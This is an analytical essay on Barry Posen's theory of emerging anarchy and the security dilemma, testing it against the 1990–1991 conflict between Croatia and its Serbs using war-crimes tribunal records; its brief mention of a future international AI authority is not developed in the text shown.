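# Emerging Anarchy: Security Dilemmas After Central Authority Fails, from Collapsed Empires to a Global AI Regime

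## Posen's argument about collapsing empires

"Emerging anarchy" is a term in international relations for the condition of groups whose common ruler is collapsing, leaving each responsible for its own security. The political scientist Barry Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, used it to explain why the end of communist rule led to war in some parts of Eurasia and not in others. He argued that groups with no wish to conquer anyone can still end up fighting, because the steps each takes for its own safety frighten its neighbours into doing the same. This reasoning came from the study of states, and it can also be applied to states that have lost treaties, protectors or agencies they relied on. It is also relevant to proposals for an international authority over advanced artificial intelligence, since such an authority, though not yet set up, could fail as empires have.

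Anarchy here means that no authority above the parties can protect them or enforce their agreements. It does not mean disorder. The world's states live in anarchy because no government stands over them, yet most are at peace with their neighbours. Posen works from realism, a school of thought which holds that anarchy makes security the first concern of any state that wants to remain independent, and that states therefore compete for power.

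### The security dilemma

John Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, argued that groups living side by side without any higher unity fear attack, so they gather power to escape the power of others. This makes the others less secure and pushes them to prepare for the worst. Nobody ever feels entirely safe, so everyone keeps accumulating power. His argument covered individuals and groups of any kind, so applying it to ethnic groups, as later writers did, was not a large step.

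Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives a two-party example from a 1903 British army memorandum about the railways that Britain and Russia might each build to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer reckoned that if only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage at considerable cost, and that if only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, the two lines would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money to end up no better or worse off. The writer therefore concluded that Britain should build. A Russian officer could have made the same argument with the names exchanged, since the writer considered a railway defensive if his own side built it and offensive if the other side did. Jervis observes that the writer strongly biased the analysis by leaving out the possibility that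 neither side would build.

Inside a country, people can usually make themselves safer without making others less safe. Bars on a house's windows, for example, don't threaten the neighbours. But a British navy large enough to keep shipping lanes open was also large enough to raid other countries' coasts and cut off their colonies, whatever the government in London wanted. Good intentions offer limited reassurance because a government cannot bind its successors, and a country that is content today may have new leaders or new ambitions in ten years.

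Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends mainly on two things. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage, by his definition, when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. If it takes more than a dollar of defensive spending to offset a dollar of offensive spending, an arms race is likely. If existing forces do better by striking first than by waiting, even a government that wants only to be left alone has a reason to attack first in a crisis. Jervis compares this situation to that of a policeman in a dark alley, facing a suspect who seems to hold a weapon.

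The other question is whether anyone can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Fixed forts can keep an invader out but cannot be used to invade, while tanks can be used for both attack and defence. Where the difference is visible, peaceful states can recognise one another and identify an aggressor by the weapons it buys. Where the same forces serve both purposes, which is known as indistinguishability, a state's forces don't reveal its intentions. During the interwar disarmament talks, the Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could draw the distinction, since a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis thinks this is too sweeping but concedes that many cases allow no clear judgement.

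Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds. In his view, most of history comes closest to the one in which offence and defence look alike but defence is stronger, so states worry but can usually wait safely. The worst is the world in which they look alike and attack is stronger, because a peaceful state has to buy the same weapons as an aggressor and use them the same way. No case fits that description completely, but Europe before 1914 came near it, largely by mistake. Most decision makers expected a short war that the attacker would win, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Evidently, a mistaken belief that attack is stronger can do much of the damage that a real advantage would.

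Jervis also argues that anarchy among states is bearable partly because states are hard to destroy. A large country can recover if a rival cheats or attacks, so it need not react to the first ambiguous sign of a threat. A person in a state of nature has no such margin for error, and a small state has less than a large one. The peoples who emerge from a fallen empire have very little, because they lack an army, a treasury and sometimes a border they can defend.

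### The puzzle and the four questions

When Posen wrote, Russians and Ukrainians were getting along relatively well. Serbs and Slovenes had fought a short, sharp clash. Serbs, Croats and Bosnian Muslims were in open war, and Armenians and Azeris seemed set for a long war of attrition. Posen objected to the common explanation that communist rule had suppressed ancient hatreds and its end had released them. This explanation applied equally to every pair of neighbours, so it could not account for why some were at war and others were not.

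Posen proposed treating the groups as if they were newly formed states. They are worse placed than established states because they have to build governments from the remains of the empire while already providing for their own defence. Each group must ask whether a neighbour is a threat, how great a threat it is, whether the threat will grow or shrink with time, and whether anything must be done immediately. Posen thinks that the collapse of an empire tends to produce alarming answers to all four questions, whatever the groups' internal politics and even with very little nationalist agitation.

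### Why a neighbour's solidarity looks like a weapon

A group first assesses its neighbour's military strength. An army formed after an empire collapses is mostly infantry, plus whatever heavier equipment it has inherited or stolen, so its power depends on how many people join and how hard they fight. Both depend on the group's solidarity, which Posen calls "groupness" and treats as a military asset. His examples of effective, motivated infantry include the French and Germans in 1914, the Chinese and North Vietnamese against the Americans, and the Iranians against Iraq. A cohesive people can use such an army to defend itself or to attack its neighbours, and the neighbours cannot tell from the army which it intends.

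Jervis may seem to disagree, since he puts citizen militias among the forces that favour defence. He argues that their short service, slow mobilisation and spirit of repelling invaders make them poorly suited to conquest abroad. Posen's discussion of armed neutrals contains a reply. Finland, Sweden and Switzerland relied heavily on infantry, and people called their armies defensive, but their most likely enemy was the much larger Soviet Union. Against similarly armed countries of their own size, all three would have had considerable offensive power. And where two peoples live close together, a militia hardly needs to travel to attack. The reply seems right for intermingled populations but weaker for peoples separated by a clear frontier and some distance.

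This makes it hard for a group to reassure its neighbours. Its solidarity alarms them, but the group needs that solidarity to survive and cannot hand it over to an inspector.

Posen argues that people who have just lost their protector judge a neighbouring group first by its capabilities, meaning what it could do if its leaders called for an attack. They also look for clues to its likely behaviour, mainly in what it did the last time nobody restrained it. That history is hard to establish. The old regime probably suppressed or altered the record of earlier rivalries to suit itself, while families passed down their own accounts, which became exaggerated over time. Because these accounts are mostly oral, each group has trouble finding out what the other believes. As the centre weakens, local politicians competing for power use their own versions in speeches to mobilise followers, and newspapers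 and broadcasters, willingly or under pressure, report current events in the same terms. The neighbouring group hears this and does the same. Each side ends up assuming the worst and preparing for it with both weapons and propaganda.

### Why attack seems to pay

Technology plays little part in Posen's account of offensive advantage. He argues that it has seldom clearly favoured either attack or defence, and that when it did, soldiers and statesmen often failed to notice. Nuclear weapons are an exception. If two neighbours both inherit a nuclear deterrent, solidarity doesn't help either side destroy the other's missiles, so solidarity frightens people less. In other cases, he argues, offensive advantage depends on geography.

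Empires often leave islands of one people inside the territory of another. A small island may be open to blockade and siege, cut off from other islands, and impossible to defend against the surrounding population. Its kin across the border may come to believe that only a rapid offensive can save it. The surrounding population may see the islanders as a fifth column to control or expel, which gives the kin more reason to hurry. This can happen even if nobody wants land for its own sake. An encircled people can also conclude that it has to attack to break out.

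Mixed settlement also favours attack on a much smaller scale. A group that wants an area containing only its own people (the Serbs introduced the term "ethnic cleansing" for this) has to frighten other civilians into leaving, and a few men with machine guns and mortars can do that to an undefended town. Posen hypothesises that such men raid instead of guarding their own villages because there are too few of them to protect every place that needs it, so they achieve more by attacking. These bands are small and fanatical, which makes them hard to control, and political leaders can deny responsibility for them. A raid also confirms what its victims already feared. He regards the rapid appearance of organised bands as a sure sign of trouble, and their presence or absence as a key determinant of whether groups avoid war.

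### Windows, depots and ceasefires

When a group acts depends partly on how it expects its relative strength to change. After a collapse, every group tries to build a state by choosing leaders, collecting taxes, and organising police and an army. Groups start from different positions and progress at different speeds because the old state's weapons, currency reserves, raw materials and factories are spread unevenly across its territory. A group that starts ahead may expect the others to catch up. It then has a window of opportunity, a period in which it is stronger than it expects to be later, and a motive for preventive war, which a group starts because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. In a pre-emptive war, by contrast, one side strikes because it believes the other is about to. Bismarck, as Jervis recalls, once described preventive war as "committing suicide from fear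 of death", but he also thought that no government that saw war as inevitable would let the enemy choose the moment.

A group whose lead rests on superior numbers has no such window, since it can expect to keep that lead. Posen thinks two rivals could both conclude that fighting sooner is better, even though logically only one of them can be better off doing so, because the calculation is complicated by allies, other enemies, outside powers and future growth.

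The old army's weapons stores make it even harder for groups to wait. When an embargo or a shortage of cash makes arms scarce, even a small cache can matter a great deal. Both poorly armed and well-armed groups want the depots, the former to make up their shortage and the latter to widen their lead. If the old regime conscripted men from every group, each has members who know which weapons to take, how to move them and how to use them right away, so each seizure strengthens the group that makes it. Posen calls such seizures "preventive expropriation" and expects them to set off a spiral of action and reaction.

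Outsiders can unintentionally create opportunities to attack. Great powers and international organisations can deal with only a few crises at a time, and anyone with a shortwave radio can learn when they are busy. A group that wants to attack but fears intervention may choose that moment. Posen argues that the United Nations adds another incentive, because it usually negotiates ceasefires rather than making peace. Two sides usually agree to a ceasefire when one is satisfied with its gains and the other fears losing more, or when both are exhausted. Peacekeepers along the ceasefire line then protect the winner's gains and to some extent legitimise them, so a group that foresees this has a reason to take what it wants early.

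### The conditions as a checklist

Posen presents these conditions as part of an argument, then compares Yugoslavia with Russia and Ukraine, where he judged the security dilemma much milder. The conditions can also be listed as questions to ask about other cases.

| Question | Answer that raises the danger | Answer that lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Can each side tell the other's defence from preparation for attack? | The same forces or assets serve for both, and cohesion is a large part of their strength | The difference is visible, or both sides hold a nuclear deterrent |
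| What does each side remember of the other? | Past massacres, retold by politicians and the media | No salient bloodletting, and leaders who do not blame the neighbour |
| Does the map favour attack? | Small exposed islands that only an offensive could rescue | Islands that are large, defensible or close to a strong kin state |
| Are there armed bands outside firm control? | They organise early and raid civilians | None have appeared |
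| Does the stronger side expect to stay stronger? | It expects its lead to fade | Its lead rests on lasting superiority in people and wealth |
| Can someone seize the old authority's assets and use them at once? | Poorly guarded stores, trained thieves, scarcity elsewhere | The holders can keep what they have |
| What will outsiders do? | They are busy, or will freeze the attacker's gains | They are likely to unite against whoever attacks first |
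| Is there a guarantor able and willing to protect the weaker side? | Only vague promises | Troops in place for a long time |

Posen doesn't weight the conditions on his list or set a threshold, and he tests them on two comparisons whose outcomes, as of 1993, he already knew. With eight questions to choose from, an analyst who knows the outcome can nearly always find some answers that fit it. Cohesion is especially hard to assess because analysts may be tempted to infer it from how hard a group later fought. The order of events and leaders' recorded beliefs at the time are better evidence than a count of the conditions met.

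A deeper difficulty is that fear and greed often produce the same behaviour. Posen acknowledges that windows also tempt those who want to expand for other reasons, and a raid on an arms depot looks the same whether the raiders are terrified or ambitious. Jervis suggests a way to separate the two when he writes that a state trapped by the dilemma would gladly give up the chance to expand in return for a guarantee of its security. If a group went on taking territory after somebody offered it real protection, its conduct looks like predation, meaning aggression for gain, but such offers are rare.

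### What outsiders can do

Posen's article proposes modest remedies. Groups drifting towards conflict should discuss their histories with each other and reconcile them where they can, perhaps at conferences funded by private foundations. He doubts this will undo generations of hatred but notes that it costs little. Outside powers could threaten *not* to act, by making clear that a new state will find little sympathy if it abuses a minority and then starts losing a war over it. This requires a way to detect the abuse. They could also arm the weaker side, though liberal democracies dislike this policy, and it is hard to work out which weapons would let a group defend itself without letting it attack. Where nuclear weapons already protect the weak from the strong, he would remove them slowly, as he advised for Ukraine.

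Posen is most pessimistic about the obvious remedy, a guarantee from a powerful outsider. Outsiders rarely have much at stake in a regional dispute. A vague humanitarian commitment will not make a vulnerable group feel safe, and it probably will not deter those who want to repress the group. In a note, he recalls that the United States stationed more than 300,000 troops and thousands of tactical nuclear warheads in Germany to make its promise to defend the country believable, and people still argued endlessly about whether it would keep that promise. Once war has begun, he expects most peace efforts to fail unless outsiders commit large forces for a very long time.

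### Fear that comes before the collapse

David Lake and Donald Rothchild (1996), in *Containing Fear*, took up the idea of emerging anarchy and argued that the trouble can start before the state fails. They trace intense ethnic conflict to collective fears of the future, or what the Belgrade academic and peace activist Vesna Pesic called "fear of the future, lived through the past". They treat a weak state as a necessary condition, but if groups can picture a future in which the state no longer protects them, they may begin to act as though it had already gone. This helps to bring the state down, so the scramble for safety can be a cause of collapse as well as a result. Collapse is therefore harder to forecast, since a state may look solid, especially if it rules by open force, when its subjects have already begun to arrange their own protection.

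Lake and Rothchild also ask why groups fail to reach a peaceful bargain, a question that Posen leaves in the background. War kills people and destroys farms and factories, so there should always be some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. Czechs and Slovaks found one and divided their country peacefully. Lake and Rothchild give three reasons why others fail. The first is that groups hide their strength and their plans, because they hope to gain by bluffing or because revealing a battle plan would ruin it. The second is the commitment problem, in which a group that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. The third is the security dilemma, a term they confine to incentives to strike pre-emptively. They think the wider spiral that Jervis and Posen describe depends on the first two obstacles.

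Their narrower usage is less common, but it helps sort Posen's conditions. His windows are largely a commitment problem, because the side that expects to decline would have less reason to fight if it could trust the other side to keep its promises later. His points about oral histories and armies whose intentions are hard to read mostly describe information problems. Only the advantages of surprise and attack belong to the security dilemma in the strict sense. Lake and Rothchild hold that any one of these three problems is enough to cause violence, so a region where defence is strong and nobody gains by striking first could still go to war.

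They agree with Posen that agitators are not the root cause of conflict. Ethnic extremists are nearly always present, and ambitious politicians exploit fear, but both succeed only when people have some reason to believe they are in danger. Belgium is polarised but peaceful, partly because its state remains robust. They therefore prefer remedies that work inside a country before it fails: power-sharing, elections that make groups depend on one another's votes, regional autonomy, and visible respect. They are, if anything, more critical of outside intervention than Posen, arguing that protection may be worse than none if the parties expect it to fade soon.

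### Whether the conditions matter at all

The newest challenge comes from another realist, Sebastian Rosato. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He contrasts this with offence-defence theory, which follows Jervis in holding that the dilemma eases when defence is strong or easy to recognise. If Rosato is right, the first question in the checklist should make little difference to whether great powers compete, and favourable geography would not free them from competing either.

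Rosato's claim conflicts with Posen's argument less than it first appears to. It concerns great powers, which are very different from village militias in a fallen empire. It also concerns competition, whereas Posen was trying in 1993 to explain war, and rivals can compete for decades without fighting. The two arguments do conflict when great powers lose an authority or an agreement they relied on. Posen's conditions would then predict a dangerous rush in some cases and calm in others, depending on what the powers can seize, hide or defend, while Rosato would expect them to compete for security almost every time.

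## Croatia and its Serbs, 1990–1991

Posen's main example of a security dilemma that ended in war is the conflict between Croatia's government and its Serbs, especially those in the Krajina, a poor region around the town of Knin. Both sides began to arm in 1990, while Yugoslavia still had a federal presidency and a federal army. Posen wrote before any court had examined these events. Since then the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the United Nations set up in The Hague, has prosecuted many of the people involved, including the Krajina's two main leaders. Milan Babić, who headed its government, pleaded guilty to persecution, and the ICTY's *Sentencing Judgement* (2004) relies mainly on facts he agreed with the prosecution. He had a reason to spread the blame, since the prosecution had promised to recommend no more than 11 years in prison in return for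 his plea and cooperation. Milan Martić, who ran the Krajina's police, went to trial, and the 2007 judgment convicting him contains a much fuller chronology.

Both peoples remembered the Second World War, when nobody restrained them. The Ustashe, Croatian fascists whom Nazi Germany put in power, murdered Serb civilians in large raids. The Chetniks, Serbian nationalist fighters, killed many Croats. Posen cites an estimate that 487,000 Serbs and 207,000 Croats died. Croats also remembered 1971, when the Communists purged Croatian party leaders who wanted more autonomy. In the late 1980s, they watched Slobodan Milošević, Serbia's leader, take away the autonomy of Kosovo and Vojvodina.

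### From the elections to the new constitution

Croatia held its first multi-party elections in April and May 1990. The nationalist Croatian Democratic Union (HDZ) won two-thirds of the seats with 41.5% of the vote, and its leader, Franjo Tuđman, became president of the republic on 30 May. The Serbian Democratic Party took control of eight municipalities, including Knin. Croats and Serbs each knew that many in the other group had voted along national lines, but they could only guess what the winners would do. This was Posen's problem of cohesion, since a group's solidarity looks the same to outsiders whether its members want protection or domination.

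Each republic organised, paid for and equipped its own reserve force, called a territorial defence. Around 23 May, before Tuđman took office, the Yugoslav People's Army confiscated the Croatian force's weapons and put them in its own stores. Posen, following a 1991 article by James Gow, dates the impounding of the heavy weapons to October, after Serbs had begun to block roads. The background findings in Martić's case give no date for the impounding.

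In October the army could have been responding to an armed standoff, but in May Croatia had done little except vote. Croatian leaders knew that a federal army had just disarmed them, and after 1971 they had reason to fear that arrests would follow. Any seizure in October came after the one in May. In Posen's terms, the army carried out a preventive expropriation when it was already much stronger, which widened Serbia's window of opportunity several months earlier than he thought. It also left the police as the main armed force under Croatian control, which helps explain why police stations mattered so much that summer.

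On 25 July Serb politicians set up an assembly at Srb, north of Knin, and declared the Serbs of Croatia sovereign and autonomous. Babić became president of its executive council and called a referendum on autonomy. On 17 August the Croatian government declared the vote illegal, and its police, according to the ICTY, moved towards several Serb-majority towns and removed weapons from the stations there. Serbs then put up barricades in and around Knin. The referendum went ahead, with 97.7% in favour.

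Posen found it hard to tell how much Croatia had meant to interfere with the vote. The finding about the police weapons, which rests mainly on the testimony of one protected witness, makes the barricades easier to understand as defence. Local Serbs knew that the new government was collecting guns from their towns and feared what would follow. The government knew that armed men had closed roads on its territory to protect a vote it considered illegal, and feared that it was losing the region. The barricades were a clear case of indistinguishability, because a barricade can keep the police away from a frightened village or hold territory for a secession.

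Croatia's new constitution is usually high on the list of Serb grievances. The ICTY chronology shows that parliament adopted it on 22 December 1990, not in the spring, when Posen says the government redefined the Serbs as a minority rather than a constituent nation. The constitution defined Croatia as the national state of the Croatian nation and guaranteed Serbs equality as citizens. Krajina Serbs believed that they had lost their standing as a constituent nation and, with it, a right to self-determination. But Serb municipalities had proclaimed the Serbian Autonomous District of Krajina on 21 December, so the constitution's adoption cannot have caused the proclamation, although the expectation of it may have. This fits Lake and Rothchild's point about groups that act on a future they fear. At this stage the district still claimed only autonomy within Croatia, under Croatian law.

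The government also required Serbs to take a loyalty oath and planned to replace Serb policemen, and some local officials, with Croats. Posen notes that it made no offer of cultural autonomy at the time. The government had just lost its reserve force's weapons, so it had an obvious reason to want policemen it could rely on. But the change would put the armed men nearest to Serb villagers under the command of a party the villagers had learned to fear. As each police station changed hands, Serb villagers lost a protector, which is how emerging anarchy begins in Posen's account.

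### Arms, police forces and the first deaths

On 4 January 1991 the Krajina's leaders created their own interior secretariat, headed by Martić, and the next day they told Croatia's interior ministry that it no longer had authority in the region. ICTY (2007) found that Croatia bought a large number of automatic weapons in late 1990 or early 1991 with the help of General Martin Špegelj. Yugoslav viewers then saw film of a shipment. When two planes carrying weapons were discovered at Zagreb airport, the federal defence secretariat accused Croatia of illegal imports, while Croatian officials said that the Soviet Union had sent the cargo for Yugoslavia.

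After the army took Croatia's weapons stores, the republic had to find replacements and could hardly buy them openly. Because it bought them secretly, Serbs learned of the purchases through the film and a denial, and they could not find out how many more rifles there were or what they were for. The imports made Croatia look more dangerous. Leaders in Belgrade could also conclude that Croatia would not stay weak for long, which gave its opponents a reason to act soon.

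The Serbs had a stronger supplier. The ICTY found that officials of Serbia's interior ministry, including Jovica Stanišić of the state security service, were meeting Krajina leaders about money, logistics and military aid as early as August 1990. In early 1991 Martić's secretariat opened a training camp at Golubić, near Knin, with Serbian money and instructors. Recruits spent about 20 days there learning ambushes, mine-laying and sniping, then went home and trained others. The judges found the training predominantly military, though some witnesses called it ordinary police training. From the end of April the security chief of the federal army's Zagreb corps gave local Serbs large amounts of infantry and artillery weapons from army depots. Here an officer supplied one side from the depots, whereas Posen had expected the groups to raid them. Croatian forces, who had no such access, later blockaded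 barracks and seized what weapons they could.

In March Croatian special police and Krajina police fought at Pakrac and at Plitvice. Babić testified that one Croat and one Serb policeman died at Plitvice. The army separated the two sides each time. Krajina Serbs could see this as protection from a government that had sent special police against them. Many Croats, who by then regarded the army as a Serb force, could see it as a way to stop the government from restoring its authority. Posen's point about peacekeepers protecting early gains applies here to an army that both sides still formally shared.

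On 1 April Babić ordered the Krajina's territorial defence to mobilise, and his council voted to join Serbia. The force's municipal units existed only on paper until August, but Croatia could not be sure of that, so it had to take the order seriously.

The first large loss of life came at the other end of the country. Vukovar, a prosperous municipality on the Danube, was 43.7% Croat and 37.4% Serb, and the ICTY heard evidence that its people lived in relative harmony until 1991. That spring, paramilitary groups from Serbia moved into the area. Followers of the nationalist politician Vojislav Šešelj settled in the Serb village of Borovo Selo, and Željko Ražnatović, known as Arkan, brought his militia to nearby Erdut. They told local Serbs that Ustashe were coming to kill them and urged them to put up barricades. After Serbs in Borovo Selo detained two Croatian policemen, five busloads of Croatian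 police raided the village on 2 May. Twelve policemen and three Serb civilians died.

The buses seemed to Serbs to prove the warning right, while Croats took the policemen's deaths as proof that armed Chetniks had returned. Small bands of the kind Posen describes had confirmed both sides' fears in a single morning. The HDZ then took over the local radio station, and the station's Serb employees began to leave. By August many Serb staff had also stopped working at the hospital. In mainly Croat districts, people looked for weapons and formed small groups of defenders. This is the clearest example in the court record of the spiral between neighbours that Posen describes, although outsiders had helped to start it.

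On 12 May, 99.8% of voters in the Krajina chose to join Serbia and stay in Yugoslavia. A week later, 94.1% of voters in the rest of Croatia chose independence, which parliament declared on 25 June. Posen thinks Croatia would have been in a stronger military position if it had waited until it was prepared. He suggests that its leaders hurried because they expected the army to imprison or kill them, and because they overestimated how much Germany would help. Serbia also had reason to hurry, because Serbs outnumbered Croats by only about two to one, Croatia was slightly richer, and recognition would bring Croatia arms and allies. Both governments could therefore believe that delay would make them less safe, as Posen's argument about windows requires.

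### The case for predation

The events so far could be explained as frightened people making each other more afraid. Many scholars reject this explanation because they think some of the leaders wanted the conflict.

V. P. Gagnon's *Ethnic Nationalism and International Conflict* (1994–95) attributes the conflict to politics within Serbia. His general claim, as summarized on the academic website E-International Relations, is that elites provoke conflict with another group because of struggles within their own. Serbia's ruling party faced reformers who wanted markets and competitive politics. If Serbs elsewhere were in danger, political debate would shift to national survival, and the party could portray the reformers as traitors. On this view, Belgrade's leaders feared losing office and had no real fear of Croatia.

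Babić's confession partly supports Gagnon. Babić told the ICTY that he had acted from "ethno-egoist motives" and had wanted to keep his political position, although he knew that his actions would lead to war and the crimes that went with it. He also said that he had feared discrimination against Serbs in an independent Croatia, and that Serbian propaganda about an imminent genocide had misled him, especially at first. His admission of ambition deserves more weight than his claims of fear, because a defendant awaiting sentence may exaggerate his fear but gains little by admitting to ambition.

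In *The Banality of "Ethnic War"* (2000), John Mueller focused on the men who did the killing rather than on the leaders. He argued that most Serbs and Croats did not want to fight each other. Many conscripts deserted or avoided service, so politicians recruited criminals, football hooligans and adventurers, who killed and looted for profit and excitement. Posen thinks leaders struggle to control such bands, but in Mueller's account the leaders recruited them. If he is right, a town's ordinary inhabitants were afraid because armed men had arrived, and their fear explains little about why the men came.

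The arrival of paramilitaries in a peaceful Vukovar and the Serbian money behind the camp at Golubić support Mueller's argument, but it cannot explain the scale of the war that followed. By the end of September about 15,000 federal soldiers were in the larger Vukovar area, and the Serb side attacked the town with tanks, heavy artillery and aircraft. Football hooligans could terrorise a village, but a siege like this required a decision by someone in command of a regular army.

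That points to Belgrade. The historian Marko Attila Hoare, writing for YU Historija, argues that Serbia's leadership informally controlled the army long before October 1991, when the Serbian and Montenegrin members of the federal presidency openly took over its powers. In 2023 the appeals chamber of the IRMCT, the court that took over the Hague tribunal's remaining cases, held Stanišić and his subordinate Franko Simatović responsible as members of a joint criminal enterprise to permanently remove most non-Serbs from large areas of Croatia and Bosnia. The two men had organised the training of Serb forces and deployed them.

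These findings establish predation by the time the enterprise existed, but not that Belgrade had planned it since 1990. Babić admitted only that the plan existed by 1 August 1991, which leaves open when it was conceived. A frightened kin state would also have armed the Krajina Serbs. And in April 1991 Milošević publicly opposed the Krajina's plan to vote on joining Serbia and insisted that the ballot mention staying in Yugoslavia. He may only have wanted better legal cover, but his conduct that spring is ambiguous, unlike the later expulsions.

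### Why people believed their leaders

Even if leaders wanted a conflict, they needed many people to support them, and Gagnon's account does not explain why those people would risk their lives for a politician's career. Rui de Figueiredo and Barry Weingast, in *The Rationality of Fear* (1999), replied that leaders could exploit fear only because it was reasonable. In their account, a leader who expects to lose power has a reason to provoke the other group. Ordinary people see the violence but cannot tell who caused it, so they have to decide whether to back a hardliner without knowing whether the danger is real.

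In a simplified version of their reasoning, such a decision needs little evidence. Let *p* be the probability that the other group intends to attack, *L* the loss to a family that is unprotected when it does, and *C* the harm from backing a hardliner when there was no danger. Backing the hardliner is the safer choice if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *C*. If being massacred is fifty times as bad as an unnecessary conflict, backing him is safer whenever *p* is above about 2%. A Serb whose grandparents had died in an Ustasha raid could easily put the chance higher than that and still believe his Croat neighbours were probably harmless.

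The new government's conduct further raised the Serbs' estimate of the threat. It removed weapons from police stations, changed the Serbs' constitutional status and ended the official use of their Cyrillic script. Each step could have had an innocent explanation, but was also what a Serb would expect if the warnings from Belgrade were true. Croats could reason the same way about the army, the barricades and the end of autonomy in Kosovo.

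On this argument, leaders may be predators while their followers are afraid. Its weakness is in calling that fear "reasonable". People judged the danger partly from broadcasts, and according to the ICTY, Belgrade television portrayed Croats indiscriminately as bloodthirsty Ustashe, while Zagreb's media presented Serbs as drunken, violent Chetniks. Politicians can manufacture a belief that is still a sensible conclusion from the news people receive. De Figueiredo and Weingast explain why people followed, but this does not excuse those who supplied the false information.

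### Whether to call it a security dilemma

Paul Roe (1999), in *The Intra-State Security Dilemma*, widened the concept to try to fit cases like this one. He proposed a "societal security dilemma", in which groups defend their identity as well as their lives. When one group strengthens its own language, symbols or status, a neighbour may fear for the survival of its culture and do the same, even if neither has weapons. This explains the dispute over the constitution and the Cyrillic script better than Posen's checklist does, because neither change directly threatened anyone's life. Croats who had waited decades for a national state could see the constitution as a guarantee of their survival as a nation, while Serbs saw it as the end of their equal standing.

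Roe later distinguished three grades of security dilemma, and in 2004 applied them to Croatia. In a tight dilemma, both sides want only security and could both have it, but they misread each other. In a regular dilemma, both still want only security, but what one side needs to feel safe actually threatens the other. In a loose dilemma, at least one side wants more than security, although fear still influences what it does.

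The grades help because the conflict changed. In the summer of 1990 much of it looks like a tight dilemma, because a firm offer of local policing, language rights and autonomy might have satisfied most Krajina Serbs without endangering Croatia. Once Croatia insisted on independence within its existing borders and the Krajina insisted on staying with Serbia, it was closer to a regular dilemma, since neither could feel safe unless the other gave way. By late August 1991, when Serb forces were expelling Croats, it was at most a loose one.

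Shiping Tang (2010) thinks this stretches the term "security dilemma" too far. He holds that a security dilemma exists only if neither side is malign, meaning that neither intentionally threatens the other. Two hostile parties can still drive each other towards war, which he calls a spiral. He considers the early Cold War a spiral but not a security dilemma, because Stalin's Soviet Union was malign. He also rejects the idea of expansion for security, because he considers any state that chooses to expand malign, whatever its motive. By this standard Croatia in 1991 was not a security dilemma, since Tang considers both Milošević and Tuđman aggressors, although he adds that Milošević's behaviour may have made Tuđman one.

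Tang's definition is clear, and it stops people from using the term to make every aggressor sound like a victim. But it excludes the case that most interested Posen, an attack made out of fear. It is also hard to apply because, as Tang acknowledges, it is hard to know what a leader really thinks at the time. The label matters less than the practical question of whether these people would have stopped if they had felt safe, which neither definition answers.

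### Evidence that separates fear from predation

We cannot answer that question from the arms purchases and barricades, but the order of events may help. If fear drove the Serb side, its preparations should have followed signs of danger, and the record is mixed. The meetings with Serbian officials began in the same month as Croatia's move against the police stations, and the army seized weapons in May, before any Croatian threat to Serbs beyond an election result. But Borisav Jović, a member of the federal presidency, recorded at a meeting with Milošević and two generals on 5 April 1991 that the Serbs in Croatia had not armed themselves and were counting on the army for protection. This weakens both accounts, because it is hard to reconcile with a long-prepared Serb uprising but also means that the Krajina Serbs still had a powerful protector and were not yet alone in the way Posen's theory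 assumes.

The treatment of civilians is more revealing. IRMCT's *Judgement Stanisic Simatovic* (2021), the trial verdict before the 2023 appeal, describes several attacks in the summer of 1991. Serb units first attacked the Croatian-held police station at Glina on 26 June, the day after the declaration of independence, and returned a month later. They met strong resistance, and there was evidence that snipers were using the church. Many Croats left the town, but the judges did not find it proved that Serb forces had targeted civilians. They reached the same conclusion about Lovinac, a Croat village that Serb forces attacked on 5 August to join two areas under their control. The judges required proof beyond reasonable doubt, so Serb forces may still have targeted civilians, but both attacks had a recognisable military purpose.

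Kijevo was a Croat village of about 350 houses inside Serb-held territory, and a frightened commander might have seen it as a fifth column. After Martić told the Croatian police there to leave, their commander evacuated all but 20 or 30 of the civilians. On 26 August the federal army and Martić's police took the village within hours. They looted and burned houses and killed about 14 people during the attack and in the following days. IRMCT found that the evidence "overwhelmingly" showed that they had targeted the Croat population. Burning the homes of people who had already left did nothing to protect Serbs from attack, but it made it much harder for the owners to return.

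The Serb offensives only partly fit Posen's argument, which predicts attacks to rescue exposed Serb settlements or to open roads between them. Lovinac fits, but on 25 and 26 August Serb forces also overran all of Baranja, where Serbs made up at most a quarter of the population. In October they moved on Ilok, a town that was normally about 7% Serb. European monitors told the ICTY that the army usually surrounded a village, shelled it and demanded its weapons, and that paramilitaries arrived during the attack or soon afterwards. Ilok was the one place where talks led to a peaceful arrangement, yet around 8,000 people, mainly Croats, still had to leave, which a rescue operation would not have required.

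Vukovar is harder to judge. The army had a real grievance there, since Croatian forces had cut off water and electricity to its barracks and fired on the soldiers inside. The army broke the blockade on 2 October but kept fighting until the town fell on 18 November. If it had wanted only to free its men, it could have withdrawn them, although the Croatian side had also refused to lay down its arms.

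This evidence suggests that fear explains a good deal of what Croatian leaders and Krajina villagers did in 1990 and early 1991, and that predation explains what Serbia's leaders and the forces under them did from late August 1991. Motives in the months between remain uncertain, and the evidence about Milošević's intentions in 1990 is thin. Posen's checklist identifies the conditions that made people easy to frighten, but it is much weaker at explaining why one side later emptied towns that posed no danger to it.

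An offer of real protection is the most direct test, and Jervis's argument implies it. The Krajina Serbs received something close to one. Under the Vance Plan, which the presidents of Croatia and Serbia signed on 23 November 1991, UN troops would demilitarise the contested areas and protect everyone living there from attack. Babić objected because he wanted the federal army to stay until a political settlement, and he lost his post over it in February 1992. The Krajina accepted the plan but never fully disarmed, and it created special police brigades equipped with territorial-defence equipment, including military vehicles repainted blue. Its leaders said that they could not resist a Croatian attack without their own forces. Their conduct seems to put territory above safety, but their fear had some basis. Croatian troops entered the UN areas several times from June 1992 onwards, and in August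 1995 they attacked again and took the Krajina.

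## Why promises fail without a guarantor

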